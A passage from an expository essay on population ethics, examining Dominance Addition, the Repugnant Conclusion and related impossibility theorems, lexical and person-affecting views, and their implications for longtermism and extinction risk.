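- Additive Anti-Repugnance: for any barely good level, there is some group of excellent lives that is always a better addition than any number of lives at that level together with a large enough number of bad enough lives. This applies whichever unaffected people exist.

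Someone who thinks that adding good lives can make an excellent world worse has no reason to doubt Non-Additive Weak Non-Sadism, because it compares whole populations.

The premises contradict one another, as the next table illustrates. The table's assumptions are that a trade-off between people is an improvement whenever total welfare rises, and that adding 100 lives at welfare 100 is better than adding any number of lives at welfare 3 along with a thousand lives at welfare −101.

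| Population | Why it is better than the one before |
|---|---|
| P: 3,022,000 people at 2 | |
| Q: 3,000,000 people at 3, 22,000 at −101 | Small gains to three million people outweigh large losses to 22,000 (both trade-off conditions) |
| R: 100 people at 100, 21,000 at −101 | Additive Anti-Repugnance, with 21,000 people at −101 unaffected |
| S: 21,100 people at −100 | The 100 best-off fall to −100 and 21,000 others gain one unit each (General Non-Elitism) |
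| P again | Non-Additive Weak Non-Sadism |

P is better than S, which is better than R, which is better than Q, which is better than P. That violates Acyclicity.

Anyone who rejects Dominance Addition must therefore reject something else. Critical-level utilitarianism violates Non-Additive Weak Non-Sadism. With a critical level of 5, S has a value of about −2.2 million and P about −9.1 million, so the theory implies that 21,100 people in agony are better than three million people with good lives. Francis considers this a sufficient reason to reject the theory.

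The average view violates Additive Anti-Repugnance, because welfare averages about 2 in Q and about −100 in R. Ng's theory ranks Q and R in the same order. More generally, Spears and Budolfson show in *Repugnant conclusions* that both aggregative and non-aggregative theories imply at least one of several slightly modified versions of the Repugnant Conclusion.

Francis supports Additive Anti-Repugnance with an example. Suppose humanity could have either an excellent future or a much larger, drab one, and that some aliens will exist in a causally isolated part of the universe whatever happens. The aliens do not seem to make the drab future any more attractive. But a defender of the average view can answer that adding the drab lives in Q is better only because the existing lives are terrible, so the larger addition raises the average more. If the unaffected people's average welfare is between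 3 and 100, adding the excellent lives is always better than adding lives at 3. The appeal of Additive Anti-Repugnance may also depend on the principle that unaffected people make no difference to which addition is better, which the average view denies.

Francis replies that once numbers can make adding drab lives better than adding excellent ones, the original objection to the Repugnant Conclusion loses its force. This seems to me too quick, since raising the average in a world of terrible lives differs from outweighing excellent lives. But real choices always add people to a world where others have already lived, and if most lives so far, including those of animals, have been bad, the average view favours drab additions in the actual world.

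Francis gives up Additive Anti-Repugnance and accepts a version of the Very Repugnant Conclusion. The alternatives seem worse. Rejecting Acyclicity exposes people to "money pumps", in which they pay for a series of exchanges that each look like an improvement, and end up with what they started with but less money. Rejecting General Non-Elitism means holding that no number of worse-off people is large enough to make helping them better than giving one better-off person a slight benefit. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has shown that the trade-off conditions can be weakened further, so that the one person faces only a tiny probability of a loss.

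By contrast, Francis finds the Repugnant Conclusion at least intelligible, because a vast population of drab lives can contain more of whatever makes life worth living. Francis suggests that those who still cannot accept it reject one of the trade-off conditions, perhaps by treating some of the populations as incomparable.

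## Ways of keeping the condition, and what it implies about the long-term future

Anyone who keeps Dominance Addition must still respond to the theorems that use it as a premise. They can accept the Repugnant Conclusion. They can claim that excellent lives are better than any number of drab ones, because no series of small losses leads from one to the other. Or they can accept each comparison between two populations but deny that these comparisons determine the right choice among three.

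### Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion

The philosopher Michael Huemer accepts the Repugnant Conclusion in *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008). He derives it by comparing three worlds, using a stronger principle than Dominance Addition called Benign Addition, which holds that making everyone who exists better off and adding people with good lives makes a population better, not merely no worse.

| World | Members | Total welfare | Average welfare |
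|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million people at 100 | 100 million | 100 |
| A+ | The same million at 101, 99 million others at 1 | 200 million | 2 |
| Z | The same 100 million people as in A+, all at 3 | 300 million | 3 |

Benign Addition implies that A+ is better than A. As in the Mere Addition Paradox, Z is better than A+, so it is also better than A.

Huemer uses "better" instead of "not worse", which rules out from the start that A and A+ are incomparable. Defenders of a range of critical levels will therefore reject his principle, though they can accept the weak wording of Dominance Addition.

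Huemer thinks the intuition against Z is unreliable because we find it hard to grasp very large numbers and underestimate how much small amounts add up to. We may also be asking which world we would rather live in, or imagining a life barely worth living as a bad one. The point about large numbers has limited force, since someone who prefers ten people at 100 to a thousand at 3 can easily picture a thousand people. The other explanations apply to small populations too.

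William MacAskill relies on premises of this kind in chapter 8 of *What We Owe the Future* (2022), which defends longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Hyde (2023), in *The Problem with Longtermism*, quotes MacAskill's description of the premises as "close to indisputable" and objects that this is what creates the paradox, since nobody would be troubled by what follows from the premises if they were doubtful.

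Hyde is right that plausible premises do not settle the matter. The argument shows only that we cannot accept all the premises and also reject the conclusion, so we have to judge which of these commitments is least credible. But MacAskill offers more than the premises. In a passage that Mises Wire quotes, he raises the Sadistic Conclusion against critical-level views. Huemer's doubts about the intuition are also a reason to trust the premises more than the rejection of Z.

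MacAskill's own working view does not quite satisfy Dominance Addition. Plant (2023), in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, notes that MacAskill adopts a low but positive critical level because of his views on moral uncertainty. Suppose the level is 0.5. If ten people gain one unit each and ninety people join them at 0.1, the gains add 10 to the population's value and the newcomers subtract 36, for a net loss of 26. Someone can consistently find the condition plausible and still hedge against being wrong, but the condition then does not fully determine the choices MacAskill recommends.

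He also signed a joint statement with 28 other scholars, including Ng and Tännsjö, titled *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh et al., 2021). The signatories hold that a theory can imply the Repugnant Conclusion and still be adequate, but they neither endorse nor reject the conclusion. They also point out that Parfit, late in his career, called his earlier reasoning a "mistake", on the grounds that an implausible conclusion is not enough to defeat a strong argument.

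The signatories have different reasons, only some of which support Dominance Addition. Some read the impossibility theorems as strong arguments for the Repugnant Conclusion, which makes sense only if they trust the theorems' premises. Others doubt that we can say which lives are worth living before deciding which additions improve a population. That doubt undermines Dominance Addition too, because the condition relies on the same idea of a good life. The statement even allows for adopting a positive critical level because Mere Addition seems implausible in realistic cases.

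### Excellent lives that no number of drab lives can match

The philosopher Roger Crisp imagines a soul choosing between two lives. One is the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who is successful and cheerful and dies at 77. The other is the life of an oyster, which contains only mild pleasure but can last as long as the soul likes. Many people think that each extra day improves the oyster's life by the same small amount, but that no number of days would make it as good as Haydn's.

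This casts doubt on Finite Fine-Grainedness, since it suggests that no finite series of small steps leads from the oyster's life to Haydn's. Carlson shows how to build a population axiology without that assumption. He represents each life by a pair of numbers (h, l), where h is the amount of higher goods, such as autonomy or love, and l is the amount of lower goods, such as mild pleasure. A life with a higher h is better, and l matters only when two lives have the same h. Populations are ranked in the same way by their total h and total l. Two lives differ slightly only if they have the same h.

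This lexical view satisfies Dominance Addition, because gains to existing people and additional good lives both raise the total. But the levelling step fails on this view, which blocks the second theorem.

1. Raise them to (5, 1) and add 9,900 people at (0, 1). The total rises from (500, 0) to (500, 10,000), so the population is better.
2. Move everyone to (0, 2). The total is now (0, 20,000), which is worse than the total we started with, and it would still be worse with any number of people.

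The view therefore violates Inequality Aversion. Carlson thinks the condition is less compelling than it sounds. It implies that even if the worse-off people each gain only one extra second of mild pleasure, enough of these seconds can make up for taking away everything that makes the best lives excellent. The condition also has little to do with equality, since the ordinary total view satisfies it while giving no weight to how welfare is distributed.

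The lexical view satisfies every condition of the fifth theorem and still avoids the Very Repugnant Conclusion. General Non-Elitism holds for each small loss, but small losses reduce only l, the second number in each pair. Someone at (5, 1) can fall to (5, 0) and then to (5, −1), but no number of these losses will bring them to (4, 0).

Arrhenius's belief that welfare comes in smallest steps does not rule this out. If h and l are whole numbers, the next level above (1, 1) is (1, 2), but infinitely many levels lie between (1, 1) and (2, 1).

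A more serious objection is that autonomy, love and meaning all seem to come in degrees, so a slight loss of any of them should make a life only slightly worse. Carlson concedes that it may be implausible for the smallest amount of one good to outweigh any amount of another. He suggests that an excellent life may instead require a combination of goods, including friendship, knowledge and freedom. Adding more pleasure to a life that has only pleasure improves it a little, but adding friendship for the first time might improve it greatly. Friendships arguably also begin by degrees, however, so this defence depends on unresolved questions about what makes a life good.

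Thornley argues in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology (Independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)* that we do not need to settle whether welfare can increase in small steps. Real choices involve risk, and risks can increase in small steps even if welfare cannot.

Suppose that a small increase in one person's risk of falling from a life with autonomy to one with only mild pleasure is acceptable if enough people with even duller lives rise to that lower level. If, for example, each trade increases the risk by one in a thousand and benefits a hundred people, then after a thousand trades the one person is certain to lose their autonomy and 100,000 others have gained a little. By transitivity, the whole change is acceptable. A series of small increases in risk can therefore lead from a life with autonomy to one with only mild pleasure, even though a series of small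 losses could not.

Thornley's condition allows the increase in risk to be as small as 10⁻¹⁰⁰. If someone had flipped a coin with that chance of landing heads a million times per millisecond since the Big Bang, the chance of even one head would be below 10⁻⁷³. The second and fifth theorems still lead from Dominance Addition to the Repugnant and Very Repugnant Conclusions when risky conditions of this kind replace Arrhenius's trade-offs.

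A defender of the lexical view has to say that some such tiny risk to one person outweighs small gains to any number of others. Ignoring probabilities below some threshold would not help, because one of the thousand trades would take the risk over the threshold, and no number of gains could make up for that trade. This conclusion is hard to accept, since people regularly take much greater risks of losing everything for a slightly better meal across town, though in that case the same person bears the risk and gets the pleasure.

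In *Population ethics under risk*, Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2025) show more generally that any impossibility theorem about populations extends to risky prospects, given State-Wise Dominance. This is roughly the principle that one prospect is better than another if it turns out better whatever happens.

### Choosing among three options

Another way to resist the Repugnant Conclusion is to treat some populations as incomparable, which blocks the chain of comparisons that leads to it. In *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024) argue that even a refined version of this approach, with degrees of incommensurability, can block the chain only by accepting serious drawbacks.

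Person-affecting views offer a different way to block the chain. On these views, an outcome's value depends on how it affects particular people, and creating a good life is not in itself an improvement. Suppose that the million people in Huemer's world A already exist. A+ is better than A because it is better for them and not bad for anyone else. Z is better than A+ because it has the same people but more welfare and less inequality. But A is better than Z because it is far better for the original million, and the other 99 million lose nothing by never existing. Each of these verdicts is consistent with Dominance Addition, but together they violate transitivity.

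We cannot tell from a cycle which world to choose when all three are available. *Repugnance and replacement* compares what different views imply about this choice.

| View | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Count only people who exist already, or who will exist whatever we choose | A+ | The original million are best off |
| Partha Dasgupta's two-step view | A | Z rules out A+, and the original million prefer A to Z |
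| Christopher Meacham's harm-minimisation view | A | People fall short of their best available outcome by the least in total |
| Caspar Hare's weak actualism | Z | It is the only world that is no worse than another for the people in it |
| Teruji Thomas's 2023 views | Z | It beats A+ and is incomparable with A |

On Dasgupta's view, we first discard any option that is worse than another with the same number of people, and then choose whichever remaining option is best for the people who will exist in any case. *Repugnance and replacement* defends choosing A in this way. If the original million chose A+ when Z was available, they would treat the newcomers unfairly. If they chose A, they would give up only their own small gain, and nobody else would exist to complain.

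This is an attractive explanation of why someone might accept that A+ is better than A and still choose A. However, it violates the version of Dominance Addition about right and wrong choices, which makes choosing A wrong if choosing A+ is wrong. Dasgupta's view is also fragile, because the first step discards A+ only if Z has exactly the same number of people. If Z contained one extra person, the first step would not discard A+, and the second step would select it.

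Person-affecting views do not always avoid the Repugnant Conclusion either. Two of those in the table favour Z, and *Narrowly person-affecting axiology* develops a ranking based on individual gains and losses that implies the conclusion.

### What follows about extinction

In one possible future, eight billion people live at welfare level 50 and are the last people ever to exist. In another, the same people live at 51, and eight trillion later people live at 20. Dominance Addition implies that the second future is not worse.

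Arrhenius's exact version of the condition would not apply to a slight improvement in eight billion unequal lives, because the improvement would not lift everyone above the level of the person who was previously best off. Even the informal version requires everyone in the original population to gain. People who have already died cannot gain, so to apply the condition we must assume that we can leave them out of the comparison.

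Even then, "not worse" is a weak conclusion. The next table compares both futures with extinction and adds a case in which survival requires present people's welfare to fall to 49.

| Ranking | Present people rise to 51 | Present people fall to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | Better by about 160 trillion units | Better by about 160 trillion units |
| All critical levels from 0 to 30 | Incomparable | Incomparable |
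| Welfare of the best-off person | Slightly better | Slightly worse |
| Critical level of 30 | Worse by about 80 trillion units | Worse by about 80 trillion units |

Only the last ranking violates the weak wording of Dominance Addition. None of the others places survival with a benefit below extinction, but they differ on whether it is better and by how much. They also differ on survival that makes existing people worse off, which the condition does not cover. It also does not cover cases where some of the additional lives are bad.

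The strong wording of Dominance Addition has further implications when combined with Inequality Aversion, another premise of the second theorem. If we start from eight billion people at welfare level 50, the two conditions imply that some larger population at 49 is at least as good. So adding enough future people can justify making present people worse off. If equalising welfare is acceptable whenever the total does not fall, about 550 million future people at 49 would be enough. But Inequality Aversion sets no upper limit on the number required, which could exceed any population that will ever be possible.

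The longtermist case for reducing the risk of extinction therefore needs several further claims:

- Adding good lives makes the future better, by an amount that keeps growing with their number.
- Future lives will be good enough overall to outweigh any bad ones.
- A small chance of saving a vast future can justify a definite cost today.
- We can affect that chance, or the quality of the distant future, in a lasting way.

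In *The New Moral Mathematics*, Setiya objects that MacAskill's argument depends on contentious claims about population ethics, and illustrates how much these claims matter. If humanity survives for another million years at a tenth of its current population, there will be eight trillion more people. Reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million then saves eight million lives in expectation, more than saving a million people today. This calculation treats creating a future person as equivalent to saving an existing one.

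Plant makes a related objection to MacAskill's summary of his case. MacAskill says that future people count, that there could be many of them, and that we can make their lives go better. Plant points out that the same could be true of philosophers without making them a key moral priority. Most people in the distant future are also hypothetical, since our choices determine whether they exist. If a policy leads to Bob being born instead of Angela, it has not made either of their lives go better. On the total view, the world is better if Bob is happier than Angela would have been, but Plant objects that MacAskill defends this controversial view in only about four pages.

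Plant also doubts that we can change the distant future. Even if the early abolitionists ended slavery 300 years sooner, which he considers a generous estimate, that is a short time compared with a million years. This objection is independent of Dominance Addition and would remain even if everyone accepted the total view.

Setiya's alternative to the longtermist calculation is neutrality, the view that additional good lives do not by themselves make the world better. Neutrality is compatible with the weak wording of Dominance Addition, so someone can accept the condition and reject the longtermist argument. But Steele argues in *Neutrality about creating good lives* (2022) that neutrality also has uncomfortable results.

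A simplified version of Steele's example begins with two people at welfare level 30. Adding a third person at 30 is neutral, meaning that the new population is incomparable with the old one. Suppose instead that the original two rise to 31 and the third person lives at 10. This is worse than having all three at 30, because there is less welfare and more inequality. So it cannot be better than the original population. If it were, three people at 30 would also be better than the original population, and adding the third person at 30 would not be neutral.

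So neutrality can cancel out a gain to everyone who already exists. Setiya thinks world peace is better than human extinction. Steele replies that, if neutrality is true, a peaceful future with many additional excellent lives is plausibly incomparable with extinction, even though present people would be much better off in that future. Someone who finds this hard to believe has a reason to replace "not worse" in the condition with Huemer's "better".

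### Past lives and the average view

The average view violates Dominance Addition and seems to place little importance on the size of the future. For example, if ten billion people live at welfare level 1, the average view implies that raising them all to 2 is better than adding any number of people at 1.5.

*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2024) shows that if a large enough background population exists whatever we do, the average view ranks our options in the same way as critical-level utilitarianism, with the critical level equal to the background population's average welfare. If a trillion background lives average 0, adding a few people at 1 raises the overall average, so it counts as an improvement even if everyone alive today is at 100.

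They estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the extinction of the dinosaurs, assuming that 100 billion were alive at any time and that a tenth of them died each year. A similar calculation for vertebrates over 500 million years gives at least 5 × 10²⁰. By comparison, if ten billion people at a time lived for a century each until the Earth became uninhabitable in a billion years, there would be about 10¹⁷ future people.

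Tarsney and Thomas then calculate how much present people should be willing to give up to reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe. They assume that ten billion present people have welfare 1, that 10¹⁷ future people would have welfare 2, and that the background average is 0. The table applies their results to a one-in-a-million reduction in risk.

| Background population | Loss per present person that the average view would justify |
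|---|---|
| None | 0.000002 |
| 10¹³ | 0.004 |
| 10²⁰ | 20 |

The last figure is twenty times a present person's lifetime welfare, almost exactly the figure the total view gives. So someone who rejects Dominance Addition because they accept the average view may still have to give extinction enormous weight, while someone who accepts both the condition and neutrality does not have to.

The result depends heavily on how well past animals lived. Many died young, so Tarsney and Thomas think their average welfare is probably close to zero and may be negative. If it is negative, the average view implies that it is better to add people whose lives are bad but less bad than the average, as in Parfit's hell. If most of the background population instead belongs to thriving alien civilisations, the critical level could be so high that adding ordinary good lives would make things worse.

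Giving small animals less weight, based on their lifespan and number of cortical neurons, reduces the estimate for mammals to about 10¹³, which still makes the future far more important than it would be with no background population.

A defender of the average view could also ignore the past and average only over lives that our choices could still affect. Tarsney and Thomas reply that people who choose at different times would then work against each other. Suppose that Ann must create either one short life at 0, which will end before Ben makes his choice, or a later life at −1. Ben will then create either three people at 5 or one person at 6. If Ann chooses the life at 0, Ben will ignore it and create the one person at 6, for an average of 3 from Ann's point of view. If she chooses the life at −1, Ben will include it in his average and create the three people at 5, for an average of 3.5.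 So Ann creates the bad life, although both would prefer the life at 0 followed by three at 5 to this outcome.
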